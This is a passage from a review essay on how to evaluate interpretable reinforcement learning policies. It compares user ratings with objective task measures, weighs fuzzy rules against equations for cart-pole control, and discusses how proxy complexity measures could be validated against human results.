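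### The effect of programming experience

Programming experience changed both the predictions and the ratings. Among people with little experience, the tree's advantage over the modified text in the confidence-weighted score was an estimated 2.2 points smaller, and the program's was 1.4 points smaller. These reductions were almost as large as the advantages themselves. Depending on how the researchers coded experience in their regression, the tree may have helped people who don't program only slightly more than the text did, and the program may have helped them no more than the text.

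More experienced participants also rated text less favorably relative to the program on usefulness, attitude and ease of use. Participants with little or no programming experience often found the program confusing, and one called it "functionally useless" for the task. People's stated preference for visual or verbal learning had no significant effect on either kind of measure.

These findings depend on few people. If the 46 participants with some experience were spread evenly, each form had only 11 or 12 of them. Participants also rated their own experience, and Tambwekar and Gombolay would prefer a short competency test in future. Still, the result is a good reason to recruit the people who will read the policy, because the best form of a tree for programmers could differ from the best form for machine operators.

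The tree's advantage over text contrasts with the driving study by Paleja and colleagues, which found no significant difference between a tree and a paragraph. That study may have been too small to detect one. The tasks also differed, since Paleja and colleagues gave people the numbers they needed, whereas here people had to judge the traffic from a clip and work out several actions in a row. A diagram may help more when the reader has to keep returning to it.

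### Feeling informed without being able to answer

In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment from *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers and colleagues also compared participants' self-ratings with how accurately they identified the agent's goal. Every participant used four kinds of explanation. After each kind, they rated from 1 to 5 how easy it had been to identify the goal and how well the explanation had helped them understand it. There were four possible goals, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

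| Explanation | Correct answers | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The video came first on every measure, so the ratings identified the best explanation, but they were much less reliable for the others. People felt the sentence helped them understand the goal almost as well as the video did, although they did little better than chance with the sentence. The expected rewards led to the second-highest accuracy but the lowest ratings.

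Confidence in individual answers did not reliably indicate accuracy either. With the video, people were right in 60.3% of the answers they felt very confident about and 31.2% of those they felt unconfident about. With the sentence, only 20.8% of the very confident answers were right. Testing only the video could therefore suggest that confidence is a reasonable substitute for accuracy.

These were explanations of neural networks, but someone who has just traced a tree to "move left" may feel the same unfounded confidence that they understand the agent.

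In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied a different task, deciding whether a new version of a policy is better than the old one. The agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants corrected its mistakes in five rounds. After each round, the system picked a new policy that fitted the corrections but could be better or worse than the old one. Except in a control group, participants then watched both policies side by side and chose which to keep.

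One group watched the policies on the board where they had just made corrections, another on a random board, and a third on a board where the two policies' scores differed most. The 280 participants also included a control group, which saw no comparison and got the new policy automatically. Average satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups that saw comparisons (4.98, 4.61 and 4.90), so measuring satisfaction alone would have missed the difference in their decisions. When an update had made the policy worse, judged over 18 boards, people who saw the most different board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, against 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected.

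Ratings can fail to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared actionable explanations with no explanation and with "placebic" ones, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. The actionable explanations improved people's scores, but the ratings in the final survey did not differ significantly.

### Measuring what people do

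Gyevnar and Towers argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should base evaluations on observable behaviour. They think ratings show people's opinions but can't establish whether an explanation works for a given problem. They also consider ratings hard to reproduce, because the results may depend on the participants and the wording of the questions. Many researchers adopt existing questionnaires without a grounding in survey design, and call an explanation successful without testing it for its purpose or on its intended audience.

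They propose to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour. This definition is too broad if taken literally, because a misleading explanation also changes behaviour. Their tasks mostly avoid this problem because they have a correct answer or a score.

Gyevnar and Towers separate debugging from human-agent teaming, because what people should be able to do with an explanation depends on why they need it. In debugging, a developer checks an agent before release or investigates a failure afterwards. In teaming, a person works with the agent while it runs. They illustrate both in a small grid world with trees, rocks and water. Farmers grow crops, soldiers protect the farmers, and skeletons try to kill everyone. The trained agent controls one soldier. In the teaming examples, a person controls the only villager, who has to farm.

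| Purpose | Task | Example in the grid world | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Predict the next action | Will the soldier move north or attack? | May be easy to guess, and explains little about long-term behaviour |
| Debugging | Identify the overall goal | Is the soldier protecting the villager or only killing skeletons? | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
| Debugging | Identify the next sub-goal | Is the soldier heading for the nearest bridge or the skeletons' cave? | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
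| Debugging | Find a change that would alter the action | Would the soldier attack if the villager stood three tiles closer? | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Teaming | Complete a task together | How high is the final score? | People may do well without an explanation |
| Teaming | Avoid conflicts | How often do the villager and the soldier get in each other's way? | Hard to measure |

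They also suggest recording the time people take in both settings, which is easy to measure but very noisy.

The teaming tasks would be a valuable addition to research on readable policies, which has mostly asked people to work out single actions. Suppose the soldier follows the rule "if a skeleton is within five tiles, attack it; otherwise stand next to the villager". Someone who has read the rule can lead the soldier towards skeletons by walking ahead of it, and plan to farm while it fights. If knowing the rule is useful, people who have read it should score higher than people who haven't. The group that hasn't read it is essential because a skilled player may do well without knowing the rule. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group without explanations in every study.

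They ran no experiment with these tasks, so their paper gives reasons for using them but no evidence of how well they work. Related studies have used similar tasks. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants had to understand the strategies of Pac-Man agents and choose a suitable agent for a given purpose, and then rated their satisfaction separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people, 37 of whom received the explanations under test. It has separate hypotheses for participants' satisfaction, trust, mental effort and ability to find the cause of an agent's failure. An explanation can then succeed on one measure and fail on another, which a single interpretability score would hide.

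Gyevnar and Towers think researchers should keep using ratings. They accept that ratings reveal preferences and may help explain whether people adopt an explanation. Researchers can also use them to check whether people's beliefs match their performance. A large mismatch is a problem in itself, since someone with a strong but mistaken belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who received no explanation.

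### How often researchers involve people

Most papers on explainable reinforcement learning use neither kind of measure. In the most recent count, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 papers, or 23%. Saulières collected papers from 12 earlier surveys, followed their citations, and searched Google Scholar for terms such as "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent". The count includes papers up to 2024 that proposed or used a method for explaining an agent or making its behaviour transparent, regardless of citation count.

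In an earlier survey, which Towers and colleagues cite, Milani and colleagues found 16 user studies in 74 papers, or 22%. The similar figures are only weak evidence that the share has stayed the same, because Saulières used their survey as one of 12 starting points and the two sets of papers overlap.

Saulières's classification also helps explain why evidence about equations is scarce. It lists 27 works under decision tree policies, 14 under rules and 6 under equations. If user studies were equally common for every form, we would expect only one or two among the works on equations.

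Estimates for explainable AI as a whole are lower but vary greatly. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. The count comes from 253 papers that explicitly used terms such as "user experiments", so it may leave out studies described in other words. *Position* (2026) used a language model to survey papers and reports 11%, but it excluded conferences and journals on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Because the methods differ so much, we can't conclude that reinforcement learning researchers test people more often than other explainable AI researchers do.

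User studies do not always involve a task. Gyevnar and Towers observe that researchers commonly favour ratings in studies with participants, so the share of papers that test what people can do with an explanation is probably well below 23%.

### The case for keeping ratings

A policy that operators can follow is no help if they refuse to use it. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose their questionnaire partly because its ratings correlate strongly with technology adoption, and they argue that developers have to balance people's willingness to adopt an explanation against its usefulness. They recommend adapting the form of the explanation to the reader, and a designer could go further and use people's preferences to choose between policies. Ratings and comments can also reveal problems that a prediction test would miss. The participants who told Silva and colleagues that they would have given up on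 the full network might have worked through it correctly if the study had required it, but an operator with other things to do would give up.

This is a good argument for measuring acceptance, but a short survey measures it only roughly. The participants in the highway study spent about 18 minutes with a simulated car they would never have to use. Tambwekar and Gombolay acknowledge that people may come to prefer a different form after longer use, and suggest a study over several days. Acceptance is also desirable only if people understand what they are accepting. It does harm if operators adopt the modified text because it feels useful and then mispredict the car more often.

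Another argument for ratings is that an objective score depends on the task. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, people who saw the most different board were best at judging whether an update helped in general, but people who saw the board they had corrected were better at judging whether it helped on that board. When the update did help on that board, they chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the other group. A researcher could therefore make either demonstration look better by choosing which question to ask.

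The results of Towers and colleagues vary in the same way. When people saw the sentence naming the next action, they correctly identified the agent whose goal was survival 46.5% of the time, but they were close to chance for the other goals. A study of only the survival goal would have made the sentence look fairly helpful. Towers and colleagues suspect that people simply tended to assume the agent's goal was survival.

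These examples show that researchers should use several tasks and choose them to match the policy's intended use. They don't show that ratings are a better general measure, because ratings also depend on the question asked. Overall satisfaction didn't differ between Solomon and colleagues' groups, but people who saw the board they had corrected agreed more strongly that the demonstration helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. This judgement was reasonable, since that board showed the effect most directly. Precise questions about what an explanation made clear may therefore be more informative than questions about satisfaction.

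The value of a rating also depends on who gives it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review by Lopes and colleagues, which concluded that satisfaction ratings are more useful from experts, who know the subject and the system, than from lay people. For example, a plant engineer can notice that a formula uses the wrong variables, while a crowdworker may notice only that it looks complicated. Most of the studies described here used lay participants, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether professionals would accept the policies.

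Researchers can also measure acceptance through behaviour. At the end of their experiment, Solomon and colleagues let participants choose whether to play the next round themselves or leave it to the agent they had trained, with a bonus that depended on the score. People who had seen the most different boards handed over control most often, but the difference was clearly significant only in comparison with the group that saw random boards. The group that saw the most different boards was also the only one in which people who handed over control had significantly better agents than people who kept it. Offering a similar choice in a study of readable policies would show whether people are willing to rely on a policy and whether they rely on the right one.

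## Why rules and equations are hard to compare

The forward simulation studies left out the plain equation, so a designer cannot use them to choose between rules and an equation. Where researchers have compared how well the two control the system, the difference is usually too small to decide the matter either.

### Two cart-pole policies with nearly the same penalty

In their 2020 paper, Hein and colleagues gave eight methods the same 10,000 recorded transitions from a simulated cart-pole and did not let them interact with the simulation itself. At each step, a policy receives a penalty of 0 if the pole is nearly upright and the cart is near the middle of the track, 1 if the pole has fallen too far or the cart has gone too far along the track, and 0.1 otherwise. A policy's score is its total penalty over 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.97, averaged over a set of starting states. A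 policy that failed at once from every start would score about 31.7, while one that kept the pole up but never brought the cart to the middle would score about 3.2.

| Policy | Penalty on the learned model | Penalty on the true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Two fuzzy rules | 2.02 | 2.72 |
| Linear equation, 6.98θ + 2θ̇ + ρ + 0.94ρ̇ | 2.00 | 2.73 |
| Linear quadratic regulator (LQR) | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller | 2.03 | 3.04 |

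The rules and the equation differ by 0.01 on the true dynamics, and their order reverses on the learned model. Over ten repetitions, the best fuzzy rule policies averaged 2.69 and the best equation policies averaged 2.71, each with a standard error of 0.03, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The LQR is also a linear equation in the same four variables, yet its penalty is 0.28 higher than the learned equation's. The choice of coefficients therefore mattered far more here than the choice between rules and an equation. The comparison is slightly unfair to the LQR, because it minimises a different objective and its design assumes that any force can be applied.

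Two policies with the same average score can behave differently. A policy that scores 2.7 could reach the middle slowly from every start, or reach it quickly from most starts and crash from a few. An engineer would want to know which of these it does, whatever form the policy takes.

Hein's doctoral dissertation, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Policies by Evolutionary Computation* (2019), compared three methods on four tasks. The first tunes a fixed number of fuzzy rules. The other two use genetic programming, one to build fuzzy rules and the other to build equations. The table gives the mean penalty on the true dynamics over ten runs, with its standard error.

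| Task | Fuzzy rules, fixed number | Fuzzy rules, genetic programming | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 42.87 ± 0.13 | 42.97 ± 0.04 | 42.97 ± 0.04 |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 2.69 ± 0.03 | 2.798 ± 0.006 | 2.71 ± 0.03 |
| Cart-pole, swinging the pole up first | 44 ± 3 | 52 ± 4 | 49 ± 7 |
| Simulated industrial plant | 6,134 ± 11 | 6,030 ± 10 | 6,150 ± 50 |

The rules from genetic programming did about 2% better than the equations on the plant and about 3% worse at balancing. An engineer who found one form much easier to read would probably accept a performance loss of that size to use it.

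That leaves readability, which nobody measured. Hein and colleagues assume that people can read both rules and equations. In the dissertation, Hein adds that earlier publications and real applications have already evaluated both with people, but he cites none of them at that point. Even if such studies exist, showing separately that people can read each would not show which one they read better.

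### Each form is smaller in its own units

The fuzzy policy contains 19 numbers: nine for each of its two rules (four centres, four widths and an output) and the slope α. The equation has four coefficients, one of which is 1 and can be left unwritten. A measure based on how many numbers each policy contains therefore favours the equation by almost five to one.

Writing the fuzzy policy as a formula makes it look worse still. The degree to which a state s fits a rule is a product of bell curves, one for each variable, which we can combine into a single exponential:

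m(s) = exp( −Σ (cⱼ − sⱼ)² / 2σⱼ² )

Here cⱼ is the rule's centre for variable j and σⱼ is its width. With four variables, this expression contains 29 symbols if we merge the 2 into the width and count each variable, constant and operation once. The full policy uses the expression twice for each rule and has 126 symbols. The equation has 13, which is also its weighted node count. We did these counts and the other calculations in this comparison by hand; they do not come from the papers.

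In words, however, the fuzzy policy is short. It has eight conditions, four for each rule, of the kind "if the pole leans about this far left, and is turning at about this speed, and the cart is about here and moving about this fast, push left". The equation is much harder to express as conditions. A finite set of rules that each compare variables with thresholds and then apply a constant force can produce only finitely many forces. The equation's output changes with every small change in the angle, so no such set can reproduce it exactly.

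An approximate copy of the equation would also need many rules. Suppose each rule covers a box in the state space and its constant output may differ from the equation's by at most 1. The equation can then vary by at most 2 within any box. If both velocities are zero, the largest possible box is about 0.14 wide in the angle and 1 wide in the position. The permitted range is 1.4 by 4.8, so the copy needs at least 47 rules. If the two velocities can each vary between −1 and 1, it needs more than 5,600.

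Copying the equation is a much stricter requirement than balancing the pole. Vos and Verwer's tree with 4 leaves was nearly optimal on the version of cart-pole that allows only two pushes. The 5,600 boxes therefore show how poorly rules of this kind suit the equation, but not how many rules a good policy needs.

A researcher could avoid choosing between these units by unfolding both policies into the same programming language. The fuzzy policy would then run much slower, because it computes exponentials at every step. A person looking at a drawing of the bell curves doesn't compute exponentials, so ranking the policies by speed might have little to do with the reader's effort.

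### Two fuzzy rules can be an equation in disguise

The two cart-pole policies may be more alike than they look. Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2017), in *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies*, used the symmetry of the task to simplify their search for rules. If pushing right is best in some state, pushing left with the same force is best in the mirror-image state. They therefore searched for only one rule of each pair and made the other by reversing the signs of the first rule's centres and output while keeping its widths. This left 10 free numbers instead of 19. The 2020 paper does not mention whether its two rules form such a pair.

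For a mirrored pair, the long formula collapses. The ratio of the two degrees of fit is

m₁ / m₂ = exp( 2 · Σ cⱼsⱼ / σⱼ² )

because the squared terms are the same for both rules and cancel. If the first rule has output o and the second −o, the weighted average of the outputs is then o · tanh(Σ cⱼsⱼ / σⱼ²), and the whole policy becomes

π(s) = tanh( αo · tanh( k₁θ + k₂θ̇ + k₃ρ + k₄ρ̇ ) ), where kⱼ = cⱼ / σⱼ²

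This is a weighted sum of the four state variables, passed twice through a function that limits its size. When the sum is small, the limits have little effect, so the policy is almost exactly linear. It has 19 symbols instead of 126. Its 10 free numbers affect the action only through five combinations: the four weights and the product αo.

If the 2020 rules are a mirrored pair, it is not surprising that they score the same as a linear equation, because the two would be different ways of writing nearly the same kind of policy. The remaining question would be which notation suits the reader.

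The weights are hard to see in the rules. Each weight is a centre divided by the square of a width, so doubling both the centre and the width halves the variable's influence. A rule centred at 0.2 with a width of 0.2 gives a weight of 5, as does a rule centred at 0.8 with a width of 0.4. The curves for these two rules would look different, but the policy would take the same actions. Few people could tell from the curves that the angle matters 3.5 times as much as its velocity, but anyone can read this off the equation.

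When the two rules have different widths, the squared terms no longer cancel and the policy can behave in unexpected ways. Take an invented policy that looks only at the pole's angle. One rule pushes left near −0.2 with a width of 0.1, and the other pushes right near 0.2 with a width of 0.3. Both rules are easy to read separately, but the combined policy pushes left only between −0.4 and −0.1, even though a reader would expect it to do so whenever the pole leans far to the left. At −0.7, the first rule fits to a degree of about 0.000004 and the second to about 0.011. Neither fits well, but the second fits far better, so the policy pushes right with nearly full strength.

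An equation can also behave like a rule. For the task of swinging the pole up, one of Hein's ten runs produced

a = −0.76ρ − 0.2θ + 1.34 / (ρ + ρ̇ + 5.51θ + θ̇)

The equation's complexity score is 20, and its penalty on the learned model, 36.5, is about the same as a neural network's. The fraction adds 13.4 to the action when the sum in its denominator is 0.1 and subtracts 13.4 when the sum is −0.1. When the sum is close to zero, the fraction outweighs everything else and the force is capped at its limit, so the policy pushes hard right if the sum is positive and hard left if it is negative. A reader who treats the equation as a smooth formula will misunderstand the policy around the upright position, where it matters most.

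### Hein's conclusion

Hein finds the methods' performance fairly straightforward to compare, but says that deciding whether rules or equations are more interpretable "remains highly subjective". He thinks the choice depends on the application domain, whether the solutions can be visualised, and later processing steps, but he does not elaborate. Visualisation helps fuzzy rules because their curves are easy to draw. Processing might mean proving a property of the policy or entering it into an existing control system, and a linear formula could make either easier.

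Because of this conclusion, Hein's graphs put the complexity of the rules on one axis and the complexity of the equations on the other. A line connects the policies of each kind that reach about the same penalty. Two fuzzy rules have a complexity of 43 on mountain car and 63 on cart-pole. He does not claim that a rule policy with a complexity of 63 is harder to read than an equation with a complexity of 13, and with separate axes he does not need to.

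Hein still draws some conclusions from the shape of the line. On mountain car, balancing and the industrial plant, equations had to grow more than rules to reduce the penalty further. On the swing-up task, a small increase in an equation's complexity reduced the penalty as much as a large increase in the complexity of the rules, and he infers that equations have the advantage there when the designer wants high performance. But the steepness of the line depends on the units. If every part of a rule counted for twice as much complexity, the line would be half as steep on every graph, and equations would look simpler relative to rules. Even then, extra complexity in an equation, relative to extra complexity in rules, would reduce the penalty more on the swing-up task than on the others.

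Calling interpretability subjective may be too strong. Two engineers might disagree about whether rules or equations are easier to interpret because one has to explain a single push and the other has to predict the effect of a stiffer hinge. Each can be right about their own task, and an experiment could test both claims if it specified the reader and the question.

### The reader's training

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several factors that may determine what kind of explanation a task requires. One is the user's expertise, which affects how they group pieces of information into larger units. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks.

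A control engineer may see the cart-pole equation as a single chunk, a familiar controller with particular settings. Hein and colleagues read it this way too. They point out that the weight on the angle is 3.5 times the weight on the angular velocity, close to the LQR's ratio of 3.8, and that both controllers give the cart's position and velocity much smaller weights. Someone without this background has to make sense of four separate terms, and someone who is unsure of algebra may have to deal with all 13 symbols.

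The same knowledge helps readers catch errors. In his dissertation, Hein prints what appears to be the same equation, but with θ̇ in place of 2θ̇. The ratio would then be about 7, which doesn't match the 3.5 in the later paper, so one version is probably a misprint. An engineer who compared the coefficients with the LQR could suspect an error, whereas a lay reader would calculate every action correctly without noticing that the formula was wrong.

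Some features of the policy can't be understood without physics, whether the policy is written as an equation or as rules. The weight on the cart's position is positive, so when the cart is to the right of the middle, the policy pushes it further right. This push is useful because it tips the pole to the left, and the cart can then move left underneath it. Neither the equation nor a pair of rules gives this reason, so a person who doesn't know it may think the push is a mistake and reject a good policy, even after reading it correctly.

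People's training can also change how much detail they want. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know over a smaller, more opaque one. If so, a plant engineer could reasonably prefer 19 numbers arranged as two recognisable situations over four unexplained coefficients. Counting the numbers would predict the opposite preference.

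### The question the reader has to answer

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local interpretability, knowing the reasons for a specific decision, from global interpretability, knowing which patterns hold in general. In cart-pole, a local question is which force the policy applies now, and a global question is how the force changes as the pole's angle grows.

The global question is easy to answer with the equation, because the angle has a fixed effect. With two fuzzy rules, the angle's effect depends on the other three variables, because they help determine how well each rule fits. This effect may even change direction, as in the invented example with unequal widths.

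For the local question, whether the rules or the equation are easier to use depends on how precise the answer must be. A person can calculate the exact force from the equation with three multiplications and three additions, but needs a computer for the rules' bell curves. If only the direction is needed, it may be enough to see which rule's centre the current state resembles more. This is quick when all four variables resemble the same centre. If the angle resembles one and the velocity the other, the reader has to weigh the two by eye, and the equation may be easier.

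In the 2017 paper, Hein and colleagues drew the bell curves for a mountain car policy, marked a few example states on them, and shaded how strongly each rule applied. They report that "with some time for consideration" they could understand the policy's output for each state. They also saw that both rules peak at nearly the same position, and concluded that position has little influence on the output. This agrees with the algebra, since a variable drops out if both rules have the same centre and width for it. It is encouraging that a picture can reveal something about the policy as a whole, but these readers had invented the method and knew the task very well, and a plant operator would have neither advantage.

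The choice between rules and equations also depends on how much time the reader has. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a decision made while a plant is operating must be understood quickly, while other users may be willing to spend hours on a model. An operator with seconds to spare might do better with a rule that names a recognisable situation, whereas an inspector with an afternoon can work out the consequences of an equation and may value its exactness more. One policy might reasonably come with both notations, especially when a mirrored pair of rules and its equation are known to take identical actions.

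### The unit of understanding

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, which are typical examples that each represent a group of cases. They point out that a prototype can contain much more information than a feature, and ask whether people can handle similar numbers of each.

The cart-pole comparison is close to an instance of this problem. Each fuzzy rule is centred on a particular state and specifies what to do in similar states, so the fuzzy policy consists of two prototypes, while the equation consists of four weighted features. The fuzzy policy has fewer parts, but each prototype contains nine numbers. A reader who can picture "pole leaning right and still falling, cart right of the middle" as one scene may handle it as a single chunk. Otherwise, the reader has a list of nine numbers for each rule, and the policy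 has 19 chunks instead of two.

Doshi-Velez and Kim list other properties besides the form and number of chunks that may affect understanding. One is compositionality, which is whether the explanation has a structure that limits how much a person must process at once. Ordinary if-then rules are compositional because only the rule that applies matters. Fuzzy rules are less compositional than they appear, because every rule contributes to every action. The equation is also somewhat compositional, since a reader can consider the two pole terms separately from the two cart terms and then add the results.

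Another property is how the chunks interact, including whether they combine linearly or monotonically. A policy is monotone in the angle if a larger angle never reduces the force to the right. Every linear equation is monotone in each of its variables. A mirrored pair of fuzzy rules is also monotone, as its formula shows, even though each bell curve rises and falls. Rules with unequal widths may not be monotone. People probably find monotone relations easier to understand. If so, two fuzzy policies with the same number of rules and parameters could differ greatly in how well people understand them.

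Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to test hypotheses like these on people. Such a test would be unusually easy for cart-pole because the mirrored rules are equivalent to an equation. An experimenter could show one group the two rules and another group the formula, then ask both groups for the action in a given state and the effect of a larger angle. Any difference in their answers would come from the notation.

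### Comparisons with people in classification

Research on classifiers has come closer to such an experiment. The user study by Huysmans and colleagues included trees, ordinary rules, oblique rules and decision tables. Oblique rules use weighted sums, which makes them the study's closest format to an equation. A decision table lists combinations of conditions in a grid, with the outcome for each. People did significantly better with the tables on accuracy, response time and confidence, and after the test they voted the tables the easiest to use.

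This is evidence that the form of a model affects what people can do with it. It doesn't settle whether rules or equations are easier to interpret, because the form that did best was a table, which the user studies of readable policies have not tried. The result suggests that those studies have been too narrow, since they could easily have presented a tree or a rule list with a few possible actions as a table.

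Freitas's 2014 review discusses decision trees, classification rules, decision tables, nearest neighbours and Bayesian networks. It does not cover plain equations, so it doesn't compare them with rules. It recommends constraints that force a model to be monotone, on the grounds that users understand and accept such models more readily. This argument should carry over to control, where an operator would rightly distrust a policy that pushes less as the pole leans further. It favours linear equations, which are monotone without any added constraint, though the positive weight on the cart's position shows that even a monotone policy can go against a reader's expectations.

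Other results carry over less well to continuous control. A classifier chooses among a few labels, so the reader of an oblique rule only has to know whether the sum exceeds the threshold. The cart-pole equation returns a force whose exact value matters. A table with constant entries would need at least 47 cells to approximate the equation for a cart and pole at rest, and thousands once they move. People's success with tables may therefore extend to policies with two or three actions, such as those for the usual mountain car task, but not to continuous control. The comparison of oblique and ordinary rules is likewise more relevant to a policy of the form "if 3θ + θ̇ > 0, push right" than to one that computes how hard to push.

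### What industrial experts have chosen

The dissertation documents one case of professionals working with learned policies of this kind. Hein reports that his equation method used previously recorded data to produce policies for several turbines in a wind farm. Domain experts interpreted and discussed the equations, then selected promising ones for use on the farm. In operation, these policies optimised power output as well as policies that nobody could read.

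This is better evidence than any claim about a model class, because people with the right training read the policies for a real purpose and acted on what they read. But the account is short, and Hein doesn't report how many experts took part, what they concluded from the equations, which candidates they rejected or whether they made any mistakes. It also mentions only equations, so we can't tell from it whether the experts would have preferred fuzzy rules.

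How the experts used the equations may be more informative than the fact that they accepted them. Genetic programming gives them many candidate equations of different complexity. Hein compared the results of ten separate runs on the simulated plant and found that equations from different runs shared terms, such as a combination of the plant's setpoint and a recent value of one control variable. An expert who sees the same term in several equations has some reason to think that it reflects the plant and not an accident of the search. Equations suit this kind of comparison because readers can easily see which terms they share. Comparing bell curves from ten sets of rules would be harder, although Hein found that the rule method selected similar variables on the same plant.

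He also says that industrial experts are often willing to accept lower predicted performance if they can easily understand and verify the strategy. The long use of PID controllers is consistent with this, but he gives no figures, and their willingness probably depends on how much power or money the simpler policy loses.

In some industries, people may have little choice about the form of a policy. Hein says that customers' demands and official specifications already require control strategies that people can understand, in forms such as signal plans for traffic lights and schedules for manufacturing. A traffic engineer who has to submit a signal plan doesn't need fuzzy rules or an equation. For such cases, Hein proposes letting genetic programming search directly among policies in the form the industry already uses. A publicly funded follow-up project in Germany was meant to explore this.

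## Checking proxies against human results

Comparing two fuzzy rules with a complexity of 63 and an equation with a complexity of 13 on one scale requires knowing how those scores relate to how well a reader understands each one. Researchers could find this out by testing people on policies with different scores. They have run such experiments on rules, classifiers and mathematical formulas, but apparently not on reinforcement learning policies.

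### What validating a proxy requires

To validate a proxy, a researcher needs several policies that score differently on it but perform equally well. For example, if the larger decision trees in a pole-balancing study also performed better, participants might guess their actions from common sense, and size would seem not to reduce interpretability.

One solution is to write a single policy at several lengths. The mountain car rule list by Shahnazari and colleagues has seven predicates, and a five-predicate version takes the same actions in every state. If people take longer with the seven-predicate version, the superfluous predicates must be the cause. Rewritten policies may not resemble the ones a learning algorithm finds, so the study should also include different policies with similar returns. The cart-pole equations that Hein and colleagues found would be suitable, because their performance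 hardly changed above a complexity of 13.

The researcher then measures the same human outcomes, such as accuracy and time in forward simulation, for every policy. These results may not agree with the proxy. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites two earlier studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable.

Finally, the researcher checks whether the proxy relates to the human outcome in the same way for every policy class and every kind of reader. This requires many policies as well as many participants. A study with 200 people and six policies gives a precise average for each policy, but only six data points for estimating the relation.

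### A hypothetical study of rules and equations

Suppose a researcher wants to check whether the number of operations per action is a good proxy for interpretability. The task has six state variables and two actions. The researcher prepares three decision trees that make 4, 8 or 12 comparisons to reach an action, and three linear equations with two, four or six variables. An equation with n variables takes n multiplications, n − 1 additions and one comparison, so the equations also need 4, 8 and 12 operations. All six policies earn the same return. Lay readers and control engineers predict the policies' actions, and both groups are equally accurate on all six. The table gives invented average times, in seconds, for each group's predictions.

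| Operations | Tree, lay readers | Equation, lay readers | Tree, engineers | Equation, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 22 | 9 | 10 |
| 8 | 16 | 42 | 15 | 16 |
| 12 | 22 | 62 | 21 | 22 |

Each extra operation adds 1.5 seconds to the time a lay reader needs for a tree and 5 seconds for an equation. A study of trees alone or equations alone would find a perfect correlation between operation count and time. When both classes are combined, the correlation falls to 0.60, and the operation count puts some pairs in the wrong order. For example, lay readers need 22 seconds for the tree with 12 operations and 42 seconds for the equation with 8, although the operation count predicts that the tree is harder.

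The researcher can still use these results to convert operation counts between the two classes. Lay readers take 4 + 1.5t seconds for a tree with t operations and 2 + 5e seconds for an equation with e operations, so an equation with 4 operations takes them as long as a tree with 12. The engineers don't need this conversion, because they take almost the same time with both forms. A designer who applied the lay conversion to engineers would reject equations that the engineers could read easily.

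Real results would be noisier, and accuracy would probably vary too. If many lay readers failed the task with the longest equation, their times would be of little use, and the researcher would have to compare accuracy first.

### Length, new concepts and repetition

Lage and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments on rules. The co-authors include Doshi-Velez and Kim, who had called for such work. The experiments used decision sets, which are collections of rules that each map a condition on the inputs to one or more outputs. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control each property separately.

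Participants read that a machine learning system had studied aliens and learned which foods they liked or which medicines they needed. Because the aliens were fictional, participants could not use what they already knew. For each alien, they did one of three tasks: choose a suitable recommendation (simulation), check a given one (verification), or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change whether a recommendation was suitable (counterfactual).

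The researchers varied three properties in separate experiments, each with a food version and a medical version:

- Size. The set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each output had 2 or 5 terms.
- New concepts. The rules used 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions, either defined by name on a separate line or written out wherever they occurred.
- Repetition. Each input condition appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

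Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of the six experiments. They analysed data from 367 and excluded the rest, mainly for failing the practice questions. The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly and to their difficulty rating, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The first number in each pair comes from the medical version and the second from the food version. An asterisk marks results that remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

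| Change | Seconds | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2\* / 1.0 | 0.05\* / 0.05\* |
| One more output term | 2.4\* / 1.6 | 0.12\* / 0.12\* |
| One more new concept | 6.0\* / 5.9\* | 0.18\* / 0.25\* |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0\* / −7.9\* | −0.23\* / −0.12 |
| One more repetition | 1.9 / 0.9 | 0.06 / 0.07 |

The paper's text reports the significant effects of length on time for the food version, but its table lists them under the medical version, so one of the two probably has its labels swapped. This matters little because the effects are similar in both versions.

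Going from 2 lines to 10 added about 8 or 9 seconds, and going from one new concept to five added about 24. A line count would therefore badly underestimate the time a new concept adds. But part of the difference may come from the number of steps in each answer rather than the difficulty of new ideas, because participants had to work through every concept to answer a question but could skip lines that didn't apply.

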